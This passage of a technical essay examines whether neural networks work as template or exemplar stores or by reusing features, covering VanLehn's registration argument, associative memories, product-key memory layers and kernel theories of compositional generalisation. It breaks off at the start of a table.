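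Yuille and Liu make an exception for tasks in which the arrangement hardly varies. They expect deep networks to do very well on medical scans, for instance, because the pancreas is always close to the duodenum. For other tasks, they think part of the solution will be compositional reuse, in which grammatical rules build structures from simpler parts. A system could learn both the parts and the rules from a limited number of examples. They also suggest that a child who can already recognise enough objects may be able to describe a new one using existing templates, and so learn it from a few examples. This version of the dictionary is close to the feature account, since its entries are building blocks instead of whole objects.

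### A store of 1,179 words

In the early 1980s, some neural-network researchers proposed that people can behave as if they followed rules when they are really using a large but finite store of templates. Kurt VanLehn's *A Critique of the Connectionist Hypothesis That Recognition Uses Templates* (1984) gives the fullest argument about search and registration. It begins with a case in which he thinks the proposal succeeds.

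In an experiment on reading, people see a string of four letters for a moment, followed by a mask such as a row of # signs, and then choose which of two letters appeared in a particular position. Compared with a jumble such as "qxrl", they are right about 17 per cent more often when the string is an English word and about 15 per cent more often when it is an invented word that follows English spelling, such as "mave". They do about as well with strings that break English spelling rules, such as "spct", which is "spat" with its vowel replaced by a consonant, so knowledge of those rules may not explain the advantage with invented words.

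A model by the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart explains all three effects without any rules of spelling or pronunciation. It stores the 1,179 most common four-letter English words. VanLehn reduces the explanation to a short formula. For each of the two letters, the formula counts how many stored words with that letter in the tested position share one, two, three or four letters with the string, multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results. The probability of choosing the right letter is that letter's total divided by the sum of both totals. This formula has the same form as the exemplar model, with the number of shared letters as the measure of similarity.

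For example, suppose the string is "mave", the choice for the first letter is between M and H, and the store contains only "made", "make", "male", "move" and "have". Each word shares three letters with "mave". Four begin with M and one with H, so the probability of the correct answer is 80 per cent. With "qxrl", the store probably has no close matches for either letter, so the probability is about 50 per cent. VanLehn's version uses no network, and he concludes that the stored words explain the main effects however the store is implemented.

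This model largely avoids the three problems. The library is small, and in McClelland and Rumelhart's network every word has its own unit, so all the words can respond at the same time. Registration is trivial because a four-letter string lines up with a four-letter word in only one way.

VanLehn doubts that the approach extends to other kinds of recognition. A word recogniser can return one of its templates as the answer, but there is no finite list of the meanings a sentence can have. He also argues that the timing of human learning counts against templates. A system that stores instances does most of its work during recognition, while a rule-based system does most of it during learning. People may need several seconds of rehearsal to learn a new word, but then recognise it in milliseconds. This argument is weak for modern neural networks, which do most of their work in training and would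 do so even if their weights held a superposition of training examples, as Domingos proposes.

### Two nested loops

VanLehn's main objection begins with a simple recognition program that has two nested loops. The outer loop goes through every stored template. The inner loop goes through every way of aligning that template's parts with the parts of the input, and the program checks how well they match in each alignment.

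A machine can find an exact match without searching the whole library. If the entries are in alphabetical order, each comparison rules out half of those remaining, so the machine could find a sentence among 10³⁰ in about 100 comparisons. In Block's tree, the machine follows one branch at each turn. Shieber points out that the machine's search time doesn't explode as its size does. An input with no exact copy is harder to look up, because alphabetical order doesn't keep similar items together. "Have" and "save" differ by one letter but are far apart in a dictionary. Without a better index, a system has to compare the input with every template, which would take about 17 minutes for a trillion templates at a billion comparisons a second.

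Parallel hardware removes this loop. Each template has its own group of units, and all the groups process the input at once. Each group still has to carry out the inner loop. VanLehn illustrates this with a later model that applied the same approach to speech. It stored words as sequences of sounds and had to match the sounds in the input to those in a stored word, which was difficult when the first sound was unclear or when someone spoke faster or slower than usual. The same matching problem occurs when a four-letter word is hidden in a string of 14 letters, where it could start at any of 11 positions (VanLehn counts 10).

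In that example the number of possibilities grows slowly, because the four letters must stay together and in order. It can grow much faster for stories. If a stored story has M roles and a new story has N characters, each role could correspond to any character, so there are N^M possible registrations. With six roles and ten characters, there are 10⁶, or a million. If no character can fill two roles, the number falls to 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 151,200.

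A template's group of units could also check all the registrations in parallel. VanLehn describes a tree of units in which the first level tries each of the N characters in the first role, the second level tries each in the second role, and so on. The tree has (N^(M+1) − 1)/(N − 1) units, which is 1,111,111 for the story with six roles. A library of 1,000 such stories would need about 1.1 billion units. Checking in parallel saves time but requires more hardware, and adding one more role multiplies the number of units by about ten.

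These numbers count possible registrations, and a system may not need to check them all. If it could recognise each role separately, it could pick the best of ten characters for each of six roles with only 60 comparisons. It might easily identify a judge in a courtroom, for example, without knowing who anyone else is. The difficulty comes from roles that depend on one another. Someone is the victim of a robbery only in relation to a robber, so the system has to consider the characters together.

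VanLehn's conclusion also does not cover "metric" registration, which depends on measurable positions and distances. If a flat picture shifts, turns or changes size as a whole, matching two of its parts determines where all the others should be. With ten candidates for each of those two parts, there are at most 100 pairs to try, however many parts the picture has. Template matching is therefore more practical for rigid shapes than for stories or sentences, whose corresponding parts may have no fixed distances between them.

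For tasks that require such registration, VanLehn considers a pure template system infeasible on either serial or parallel machines. He allows that people might use one anyway, on some undiscovered kind of hardware that registers templates very quickly. A similarity measure that aligned corresponding parts would also change the calculation. VanLehn's alternative is to divide the templates into parts.

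### When templates become rules

A large template can consist of smaller ones, which VanLehn calls subtemplates. Suppose the story with six roles contains a robbery (robber, victim and witness) and a trial (judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer). There are 10³, or 1,000, ways to fill the robbery's roles from ten characters, and another 1,000 ways to fill the trial's. If the system can't reject any of these assignments until it considers the whole story, it still has to check 1,000 × 1,000 combinations, as many as it would without subtemplates.

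The savings come from constraints that apply within each subtemplate. In the robbery, one character must take something from another while a third watches. Suppose this leaves only ten of the 1,000 assignments, and the constraints on the trial also leave ten. The system then has to check only 100 combinations of the two, for example to see whether the prosecutor questions the witness to the robbery. Adding the 2,000 checks within the subtemplates gives 2,100 checks instead of a million.

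VanLehn adds that sharing subtemplates helps. Suppose there are ten types of opening and ten types of ending, each with three roles, and a library contains all 100 combinations. If the system treats each combination as a separate template, it has 100 million registrations to check. With shared subtemplates, it first checks 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 assignments within the openings and endings. If ten assignments survive for each subtemplate, it then checks 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations, for a total of 30,000 checks. Sharing also reduces storage, because the library holds 20 subtemplates and a list of permitted pairs instead of 100 complete stories.

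VanLehn's example of a hierarchy with shared and constrained subtemplates is a small grammar of English. A sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A noun phrase consists of a determiner such as "the", any number of adjectives and a noun. The same noun-phrase subtemplate can be the subject of a sentence, the object of a verb or part of a prepositional phrase such as "on the table". Since the grammar sets no limit on the number of adjectives, a few lines cover an unlimited number of sentences. VanLehn argues that a recogniser with this structure is no longer an alternative to rules, because it "is a rule-based system".

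This is right about the grammar, which accepts or rejects each phrase outright and so counts as a rule in Hahn and Chater's scheme too. But the savings don't require strict matching. A subtemplate could match to a degree, as long as the system could drop an assignment early when the match was poor. The car detector in InceptionV1 combines graded matches without a grammar.

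## When the objection fails for learned representations

VanLehn, Shieber, and Yuille and Liu mostly counted templates for raw inputs, such as sentences, stories and photographs. A trained network works with learned representations, which can also serve as its templates. Supporters of the stored-example account can therefore reply that a network matches templates in parallel, stores them in superposition, looks them up quickly or needs fewer of them. Each reply removes a different computational burden, but the network must still register the input, that is, align it with a template.

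### Comparing an input with every template at once

VanLehn accepted that parallel hardware removes the loop over templates. Modern networks run on such hardware, and their most basic operation is comparing an input with many templates. In the key-value reading of a language model's feed-forward layer, for example, the templates are the keys. Common sizes are 4,096 numbers for the input and 16,384 keys for the layer. Each comparison is a dot product with 4,096 multiplications, so all the comparisons take 4,096 × 16,384, or about 67 million. They form a single matrix product and can run in parallel. A processor that performs 100 trillion multiplications a second finishes in less than a millionth of a second.

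Parallel matching shortens the wait, but the work still grows in proportion to the number of templates. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* by adding a store of keys to a small language model. When the model compared each input with 16,384 keys separately, it processed 35,000 words a second. With about a million keys, it processed only 1,200. Searching a trillion keys of 4,096 numbers each would take the same hypothetical processor about 41 seconds for every token, and would require storing four thousand trillion numbers. Parallel matching therefore solves the search problem for a library of thousands of templates, but not for the libraries that the critics had in mind.

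### Many memories in one set of weights

Superposition could reduce both storage and search. Domingos points out that an ordinary kernel machine needs more memory and computation as its training set grows. Training one on a million examples usually involves a table of a trillion similarities, one for each pair, and the finished machine has to keep many of the examples and compare each query with them. If a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, the network doesn't need the table or the stored examples, and its size stays the same however many examples it trains on.

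The saving is real, but a fixed number of weights can hold only a fixed amount of information. Ten billion weights of 16 bits each hold at most 160 billion bits. A training text of a trillion words contains about 5 trillion bits, at Shieber's estimate of five bits per word, so the weights can't preserve all of it. The weights also don't show which examples were superposed. The linear model with the weights (2, 3) could have trained on (1, 0) and (0, 1), or on (1, 1) and (1, 0). Domingos leaves open how to balance accuracy against the memory and computation needed to store and match the superposed examples.

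Research on associative memories gives exact figures for this trade-off. An associative memory recalls a whole pattern from an incomplete or noisy version of it. John Hopfield published the classic design in 1982. It has N units that each take the value 1 or −1, and a memory is one setting of all the units. The overlap between the network's current state and a memory is the number of units that agree minus the number that disagree. Up to a constant factor, the network's energy is minus the sum of the squared overlaps with all its memories. The network starts from the pattern it receives and flips one unit at a time whenever this lowers the energy. If recall succeeds, it stops at the memory that most resembles the starting pattern.

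Because the overlaps are squared, the network can combine all its memories in a single set of weights, one for each pair of units. Each weight is the sum, over all memories, of the product of the two units' values. A network of 100 units has 4,950 such weights, however many memories it stores. This is the simplest form of superposition. Once the number of random memories exceeds about 14 per cent of the number of units, memories begin to merge into states that match none of them.

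Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, raised the capacity by replacing the square of the overlap with a higher power n. Suppose a network of 100 units is in the state of one of its memories, so its overlap with that memory is 100. If one unit flips, the overlap drops to 98 and its square drops by 396. An unrelated memory typically has an overlap of about 10, so the same flip changes its square by about 40 in either direction. The changes from K unrelated memories typically add up to about 40√K. With around 100 of them, their total is as large as the change from the correct memory, and the sum over all memories no longer reliably indicates whether the flip was a mistake.

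| Power n | Change from the correct memory | Typical change from one unrelated memory | Memories recalled without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 396 | 40 | 11 |
| 3 | 58,808 | 600 | 360 |
| 4 | 7,763,184 | 8,000 | 7,240 |

The last column gives Krotov and Hopfield's theoretical limits for 100 units, which are low because perfect recall requires a wide margin. For N units, the limit grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹/ln N. To test the theory, they stored 2,000 random memories in 100 units and started the network from 10,000 random states. With n = 2 or 3, the network could not reconstruct the memories. With n = 4 it usually recalled one perfectly, and with n = 5 or more it did so every time.

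The higher power reduces confusion between memories, but it doesn't save space. With n = 4, merging the memories into shared weights would take about 3.9 million weights, one for each set of four units, while 7,240 separate memories of 100 bits take up only 724,000 bits. Keeping the memories as a list and comparing the input with each one, as the formula does, takes less space.

A three-unit example shows the effect of the higher power. The first two units are inputs, and the third should be 1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, which is two-bit parity. Krotov and Hopfield stored all four correct combinations as memories. For the inputs 1 and −1, setting the third unit to 1 gives overlaps of 3, −1, −1 and −1, and setting it to −1 gives −3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 either way, so the classic network can't distinguish the two answers. The cubes add up to 24 for the correct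 answer and −24 for the wrong one. But because the network has stored every possible case, it recalls the answers without generalising.

### From features to prototypes

The power n also affects what a network stores when it learns its memories from data. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 adjustable memories on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. Each memory contained a pattern of pixels and a vote for or against each of the ten digits. They used a version of the power function that sets negative overlaps to zero.

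With n = 2 or 3, the learned memories did not look like digits. Most of them voted for three to five digits, as a feature shared by several digits would, and many memories contributed to each decision. With n = 30, most memories looked like whole digits or large parts of digits, and more than 40 per cent voted for only one digit. For over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, no other memory contributed 90 per cent as much as the strongest one. The networks at both ends of the range classified the digits about equally well.

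A high power n favours prototypes because the best match dominates. A memory with twice the overlap of another counts four times as much when n = 2 but about a billion times as much when n = 30. One memory then has to hold all the information about a digit, whereas with a low power the information can be spread across several.

Krotov and Hopfield also proved that one update of their memory is equivalent to a conventional network with a single hidden layer. Each memory becomes a hidden unit, and the power n determines how the unit responds to its input. The common ReLU unit corresponds to n = 2, which is at the feature end of the range. The same equations can therefore describe features or templates, depending on n. At the template end, however, the 2,000 memories summarised 60,000 training images, so they were prototypes rather than copies of individual examples.

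How a network is trained may matter as much as the power in its matching formula. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) reports prototype behaviour with n = 2, where Krotov and Hopfield had found only features. Its networks were classic Hopfield networks trained by Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together, whereas Krotov and Hopfield trained theirs by backpropagation.

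### Attention as an associative memory

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended this work to patterns made of continuous numbers, like a network's representations. Their network replaces its current state ξ with a weighted average of the stored patterns:

ξ(new) = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ · ξ) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ · ξ)

Here xᵢ is a stored pattern and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. The weights have the same form as in the exemplar model, except that they use a dot product instead of a distance. The output is a weighted sum of the patterns themselves, rather than of their category labels as in the exemplar model.

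The number of random patterns that the network can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that it is at least √p × c^((d−1)/4), where p is the allowed probability of failure and c depends mainly on β and the patterns' length. For one of their choices of constants, with p = 0.001, the formula guarantees about seven patterns in 20 dimensions and about 45 billion in 100 dimensions. But to use that capacity, the network would have to keep 45 billion lists of 100 numbers and compare its input with all of them. As with Krotov and Hopfield's memories, the exponential capacity measures how many patterns the network can keep apart, not how much it can compress them.

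The result also requires the patterns to be well separated, as *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) notes. Random patterns in many dimensions are nearly always far apart, but photographs of similar dogs are not. Suppose a query's dot products with three stored patterns are 10, 9 and 0, and β is 1. The weights are then 73 per cent, 27 per cent and almost zero, so the network returns a blend of the first two patterns. With β = 5, the first pattern gets 99 per cent. Ramsauer and colleagues show that a group of similar patterns can share one stable state near their average, so a memory that stores individual examples may retrieve a prototype. If no pattern is well separated from the others, the network returns roughly the average of all of them. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) addresses this by replacing the exponential weights with ones that can be exactly zero, which makes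 exact retrieval possible while keeping the exponential capacity.

The update rule is the formula for attention in a transformer when β is set to 1/√d and the usual learned transformations are applied to the inputs and outputs. The patterns in an attention layer come from the text that the model is currently processing, not from its training examples, so this equivalence does not show that every language model contains a huge store of examples. The layer stores only as many patterns as the text has tokens. Attention also often averages patterns instead of retrieving a single one. In the transformers that Ramsauer and colleagues examined, attention tended to average over the whole text in the first layers and over a subset of it in higher layers.

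### A million keys from two short lists

A system can also search a large library without comparing the input with every entry. Lample and colleagues did this with product keys. Their method splits the query, a list of 512 numbers, into two halves and compares each half with its own list of 1,024 half-keys. Every pairing of a half-key from the first list with one from the second counts as a full key, so there are about a million full keys (1,024 × 1,024). Each full key has its own value, a separate list of learned numbers.

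The score of a full key is the sum of the scores of its halves. To find the 32 best full keys, the layer finds the 32 best half-keys in each list and scores the 1,024 possible pairs. This search can't miss any of the 32 best full keys. If a full key contained a half-key outside the best 32, replacing that half with any of the 32 would raise the score, so at least 32 other full keys would rank above it. Comparing the query with a million separate keys would take 537 million multiplications, while this method takes about 524,000. The layer then outputs a weighted sum of the 32 selected values.

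With product keys, the model that had slowed to 1,200 words a second ran at 35,700, almost the same speed as with the smallest memory. The extra capacity also improved predictions. Lample and colleagues trained larger models on 28 billion words of news and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. A 12-layer model with one memory layer reached a perplexity of 15.6, better than the 16.0 of a 24-layer model without a memory, and ran almost twice as fast.

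Product keys remove most of the computation needed for search, but the model still has to store a million values. The method also restricts which keys are possible. If the library contains the keys (A, a) and (B, b), it must also contain (A, b) and (B, a), so it cannot index an arbitrary million training examples by their own representations. Each half-key occurs in many full keys, so the index relies on compositional reuse, although each value belongs to only one combination.

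*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) increased the number of keys to 64 million, giving the memory 128 billion adjustable numbers. Searching it requires only two lists of about 8,000 half-keys each. On factual questions, a model with this memory and 1.3 billion other weights came close to a model with 7 billion weights that had used ten times as much computation in training. In a smaller model, an improved memory with a million values raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 17.7 to 28.1, but raised the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, only from 67.5 to 71.2.

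Berges and colleagues replaced ordinary feed-forward layers with memory layers. Replacing up to three improved performance, but replacing more made it worse, even though all the memory layers shared one store. The ordinary layers evidently did something that the lookup could not. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) applied product keys to a memory that a network also writes to as it processes a text, so fast lookup can also retrieve information that the model did not learn in training.

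### Dividing capacity between lookup and computation

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a language model's capacity should go to lookup. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepSeek, built a memory called Engram that needs no search. At each position in a text, Engram uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens to calculate where to look in a table. The table's entries are lists of numbers learned during training.

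The storage objection applies to this design. Merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple" leaves a vocabulary of almost 100,000 tokens, so there are nearly 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences. Cheng and colleagues call storing a separate entry for each one intractable. Engram instead uses hashing, a fixed calculation that assigns each sequence to one of a limited number of slots. Different sequences sometimes share a slot and interfere with each other, so the model looks up each sequence in eight tables that assign slots differently. Two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in all eight. A gate then compares the retrieved entry with the model's representation of the wider text and reduces the entry's influence if they don't fit.

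The comparison used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so most of the weights are inactive at any moment. Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of weights and the computation per token fixed, and moved some of the inactive weights from the experts to the lookup table. Prediction was best when the table had about 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive weights. When it had 60 per cent, the model did only about as well as one with no table. They conclude that memory cannot replace computation when the total number of weights is fixed.

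Cheng and colleagues then trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts and no table, and the other had 55 experts and a table with 5.7 billion weights. The model with the table scored higher on TriviaQA (50.7 against 48.8), but its lead was larger on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (55.9 against 50.9). They explain this by arguing that a table that supplies common phrases early on leaves the remaining layers free for other tasks. Earlier research had found that a language model can take six layers to combine the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a single meaning. Consistent with their explanation, the representations in the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the other model.

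Switching off the table in the finished model cut TriviaQA scores to 29 per cent of their previous level but left scores on C3, a reading comprehension test, at 93 per cent. The exact percentages are hard to interpret, because the model had always trained with the table and had learned to rely on it. But the difference suggests that the table mainly stored facts, and that reading comprehension depended mostly on the rest of the model.

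The size of the stored units matters more to the dispute about generalisation than the size of the table. Engram stores phrases of two or three tokens, which can occur in any number of texts. When Cheng and colleagues gave part of a fixed amount of memory to sequences of four tokens, prediction became slightly worse, probably because this left less room for the more frequent short phrases. They don't rule out that longer sequences would help in a larger memory. But in the models they tested, lookup worked best for small fragments that the rest of the network could combine, not for whole solved problems of the kind Ruthenis describes. These are the developers' own results, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

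### Fewer templates through learned similarity

The last reply is that the objection overcounts the templates needed. Suppose inputs vary along 100 dimensions, each with two possible values. This gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cells, and no library could hold a template for each one. If only ten of those dimensions affect the answer, and the system's measure of similarity ignores the other 90, the system needs only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, templates. The number of independent dimensions that affect similarity is called the effective dimension of the representation. In the exemplar model, reducing it from 100 to ten means setting 90 of the attention weights to zero.

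The same reasoning applies to Yuille and Liu's object with 13 settings, which needs about 1.6 million templates if the system distinguishes three values of each setting. If the representation is also unaffected by ten of the settings, such as the lighting and the camera's position, 27 templates (3³) are enough. Learned similarity therefore reduces both the storage and the search required.

Different questions depend on different dimensions, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten dimensions out of 100, but the system doesn't need a separate library for each choice. If every dimension takes either value with equal probability, 45,000 random examples will almost certainly include every combination of values for every set of ten dimensions. An exemplar model that could shift its attention to the right ten dimensions could then answer any question that depends on only those ten, as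 long as the store contained the answer for each example. This is a strong argument for stored examples, since 45,000 is a small number for a modern computer. The remaining difficulty is finding the right ten dimensions for each question.

Learned similarity doesn't help when the answer depends on all the dimensions at once, as parity does. A representation that recorded the parity would need only two templates, but computing that representation would already have solved the problem. Domingos argues that path kernels do better than fixed ones on functions that vary often, but they have this advantage only if training has produced gradients that group the right inputs together.

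These calculations use invented dimensions. The effective dimension of a real representation depends on the network, the layer and the task. A language model has to answer many kinds of question, so it can't discard as much information as a network that only tells cats from dogs. Experiments show that the choice of representation matters. Lample and colleagues tried a memory in each layer of a six-layer model. It worked worst in the first layer, close to the raw tokens, with a perplexity of 21.5, and best in the fifth, with 19.8. They suspect that a memory needs more abstract inputs, and later layers to process what it returns. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, networks learned to give synonymous groups of features nearly the same representation, which is one way training can reduce the number of cases.

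### Registration, new combinations and the source of similarity

A matrix product compares each number in the input with the number in the same position in each key, so it works only if corresponding parts are already in the same positions. If a system stores "have" in the first four letter slots and the input is shifted one slot to the right, it compares "h" with a blank and "a" with "h", and finds no match. Product keys have the same limitation, and Engram's table treats a phrase with one word inserted as a different sequence.

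A network can register an input before it searches for a matching template. Attention layers can gather information from different positions, so they could put the robber in a story into the same part of the representation wherever the robber appears in the text. Two stories about robberies would then be easy to compare. But roles such as robber and victim depend on each other, so the network first has to compare the characters with one another, probably over several layers. Registration therefore still takes computation, but the network does it while preparing the input instead of during the search, and has to learn how to do it.

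New combinations are also a problem for a fast lookup. Suppose one list of half-keys distinguishes colours and the other distinguishes shapes. A slot for red stars then exists even if no red star occurred in training. Training changes only the values that the layer selects, so a slot it never selected still holds its initial value. The search also returns slots for other red objects and other stars, whose values have been trained. Suppose an object's price is the sum of an amount for its colour and an amount for its shape, with 8 for red, 6 for a star and 2 for any other colour or shape. The other red objects cost 10 and the other stars cost 8. If both kinds count equally, the lookup gives a price of 9, halfway between the 4 that most objects cost and the correct 14. A system with separate features for colour and shape adds 8 and 6 and gets the right answer.

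The same difficulty affects the library of 1,024 templates if some of its cells have no example. The system ignores the other 90 dimensions, so it treats two inputs as equivalent when they agree on the ten that matter, but this doesn't help with a combination of those ten that never occurred. The system then has to rely on neighbouring cells, which works only if the answer changes gradually from one cell to the next.

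Finally, the network's measure of similarity depends on its earlier layers. To ignore 90 dimensions and keep ten, these layers must detect the ten relevant properties in inputs that differ in every other respect. In an image network, they may do this with detectors for curves, wheels or eyes, which many objects share. In that case, a small library of templates is enough because reusable features have already reduced the input to the relevant properties. The objection about size therefore fails against templates for learned representations, but such a system is not a pure template system because it also relies on reusable features.

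## Tests on new combinations of familiar parts

Researchers usually test a network on examples set aside at random. Such a test rarely shows whether the network stores examples or reuses features. If a network trains on 500 of the 10,000 coloured objects, about five are red stars. Another red star differs from those five only in size and position. If the price depends on colour and shape, copying the price of the nearest example works as well as adding the values of the two features. In a new-combination test, researchers remove every red star from the training data but keep the other red objects and the other stars. The training examples nearest to a red star then have the wrong colour or shape, so copying or averaging their prices gives the wrong answer.

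In a well-known test of this kind, which used written commands, recurrent networks (which read a text one word at a time) learned "run", "run twice" and "jump" but failed on "jump twice", according to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023). A network that had learned what "twice" does to any verb would have succeeded. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) makes the more general point that the test is trivial for a network that has learned the grammar behind the data, however researchers divide them.

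A failure shows that a particular network did not learn the general procedure, though another network of the same design might. In *Memorize or generalize?* (2018), whether a recurrent network found a compositional solution depended on minor details of training, such as the order of the tasks.

Success is harder to interpret, since a kernel machine that counts shared properties also predicts the correct price for a new red star. A network's training may also have included practice at recombining things. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that one can argue that networks that pass these tests are not generalising outside their training distributions at all. Outsiders can seldom check which combinations occurred in the training of large language models, including those whose ARC-AGI scores have risen sharply.

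Even a network that learns a task in parts may not represent it that way. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes a task in which the answer is "no" only if two hidden properties both hold. Someone who knows neither property has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Knowing one reduces this to 0.5 bits, and knowing both removes it. A small network learned the task in two stages that matched these reductions, picking up one property after about 750 training steps and the other after about 12,550. According to the paper, this single run doesn't establish that the network computes the two properties internally and then combines them.

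### Similarity that depends only on shared parts

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out which tests on new combinations a kernel machine can pass. Their theory covers machines with a fixed kernel, and very wide networks approximate such machines under lazy training. It assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then equally similar to a blue circle and a red square, and less similar to a blue square. They prove that an extremely wide network with random weights preserves this property, so the theory still applies when such layers are added.

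The case with two components needs only a little algebra. Let k₀, k₁ and k₂ be the similarity of two inputs that share no components, one component or both. If no training example is a red star, each one shares only its colour, only its shape or nothing with the new red star. The machine's weighted sum of similarities is therefore

f(red star) = k₀A + (k₁ − k₀)A(red) + (k₁ − k₀)A(star)

Here A is the sum of all the coefficients, A(red) is the sum for the red examples and A(star) is the sum for the stars. The first term is the same for every new combination, so the output amounts to a value for red plus a value for star. For a combination that occurred in training, the output has a third term, the combination's own coefficient times (k₂ − 2k₁ + k₀). The machine can fit any training data with this term, but the output for a new combination doesn't include it.

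The full theorem extends this to any number of components:

f(x) = Σ f_J(x_J)

The sum runs over every set J of the input's components that occurred together in at least one training example. Suppose the training data contain large red objects and large stars, but no red stars. For a large red star, the machine adds up values for large, red and star, and for the conjunctions large-red and large-star. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. A machine that consists only of stored examples and their coefficients therefore treats a new combination as a feature model would, so passing a test in which the parts add up is not evidence against the stored-examples account.

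### Why addition can generalise and equivalence cannot

In the task that Lippl and Stachenfeld call symbolic addition, each component has a hidden value and the correct answer is the sum of the two values. This is the form the theorem requires, so a kernel machine can generalise. If A ranks above B and B above C, a kernel machine can also infer that A ranks above C by giving each item a score and subtracting the second score from the first.

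Equivalence looks similar but is impossible. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. The machine learns from pairs such as A–B and B–C, and should give a positive output for two items from the same group and a negative output otherwise. For a new pair, its output is u(first item) + v(second item). The pairs A–C and D–F should both be positive, so

u(A) + v(C) + u(D) + v(F) > 0

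The pairs A–F and D–C should both be negative, so

u(A) + v(F) + u(D) + v(C) < 0

Both lines add up the same four numbers, so they can't both be true. If all four pairs are new, no choice of coefficients avoids this, even though the machine can learn every training pair perfectly. The limit comes from the fixed measure of similarity. A network that learned to give A, B and C similar representations would no longer meet the theorem's assumption. Lippl and Stachenfeld accept that other ways of learning could solve such tasks.

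### How memorised pairs distort the answer

A model that can represent the right solution may not learn it. Let S be the share of the representation that encodes each single component. With two components, the remaining share, 1 − 2S, encodes the pair as a whole. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. This solution spreads the weight across every part of the representation that helps predict the answer, including the part that encodes the whole pair.

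Suppose the numbers run from −4 to 4, the training data contain every pair with at least one 0, and S is 0.4. The pair (3, 0) has the answer 3. The machine divides this answer between the number 3 and the whole pair in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, so the number gets a value of 2 and the pair gets 1. The 0 gets nothing, because the positive and negative examples cancel. The pair (0, 3) works the same way. For the new pair (3, 3), the machine adds the two values of 2 but has no value for the pair, so it answers 4 instead of 6.

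Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. They prove that every new answer shrinks by the same factor:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is how many of the numbers are paired with every other number in training. In the example only 0 is, so p = 1 and m = 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. The formula assumes that these p numbers average zero, as the full set does. The table gives the machine's answer to 3 + 3.

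| Share for each number (S) | Share for the pair | p = 1 | p = 3 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

A larger p helps because each number then occurs in several pairs, all of which add to its value, whereas the value of a whole pair comes from that pair alone. It makes no difference whether the new numbers lie inside or outside the range of the p numbers. In the limit of infinitely many random ReLU layers, the representation encodes only the whole combination, so the machine is a lookup table and does not generalise to any new combination.

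### Shortcuts and deep networks

Another of their tasks adds context as a third component. In context 1 an object's colour determines its category, and in context 2 its shape does. Three of the six colours and three of the six shapes indicate category 1, and the rest indicate category 2. A kernel machine can in principle solve this task by using a value for each context-colour pair and each context-shape pair.

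The hardest version leaves out every object whose colour indicates category 2 and whose shape indicates category 1. In the remaining data, category 1 is correct two thirds of the time in context 1, and category 2 is correct two thirds of the time in context 2, so a machine can rely on the context alone and memorise the exceptions. This shortcut is wrong every time on the objects that Lippl and Stachenfeld left out. Each kernel machine they tried got all of the new cases right or all of them wrong, depending on how strongly its representation encoded pairs. In an easier version, the context predicts only nine sixteenths of the training answers, and many more machines succeeded.

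Deep networks can change their representations during training, so the theory may not apply to them. To test it on such networks, Lippl and Stachenfeld placed two images side by side and gave each image category a hidden value. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on small colour photographs. Residual networks are deep convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and vision transformers apply attention to patches of an image.

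On new pairs, all three kinds of network gave answers that were too small by a roughly constant factor. The answers shrank less when p was larger, as the formula predicts. They shrank more when the two digits were closer together. A convolutional network's small detectors can then respond to both digits at once, which gives the pair a larger share of the representation. Distance had only a slight effect on the transformers. The formula fit less closely for the networks trained on photographs, which did not fully learn their training data.

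The shortcut also appeared. All three kinds of network did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task and better than chance on the two easier ones. The results on these tasks therefore do not clearly favour either account. The networks added up values for separate parts, but some memorisation of whole combinations distorted the sums. Lippl and Stachenfeld used only tasks that additive models can solve and did not test language models.

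### Exemplar bias and rule bias

In these tasks, the correct answer depends on every part or on a rule that changes with the context. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) studies a simpler case, in which one property determines the label and a second is irrelevant. In its illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The test item is always a green circle, which never occurs in training. The table compares a learner that looks for the simplest rule with the exemplar formula, using a factor of 0.30 for each mismatch and equal numbers of both labels.

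| Condition | Training items | Simplest rule | Exemplar formula |
|---|---|---|---|
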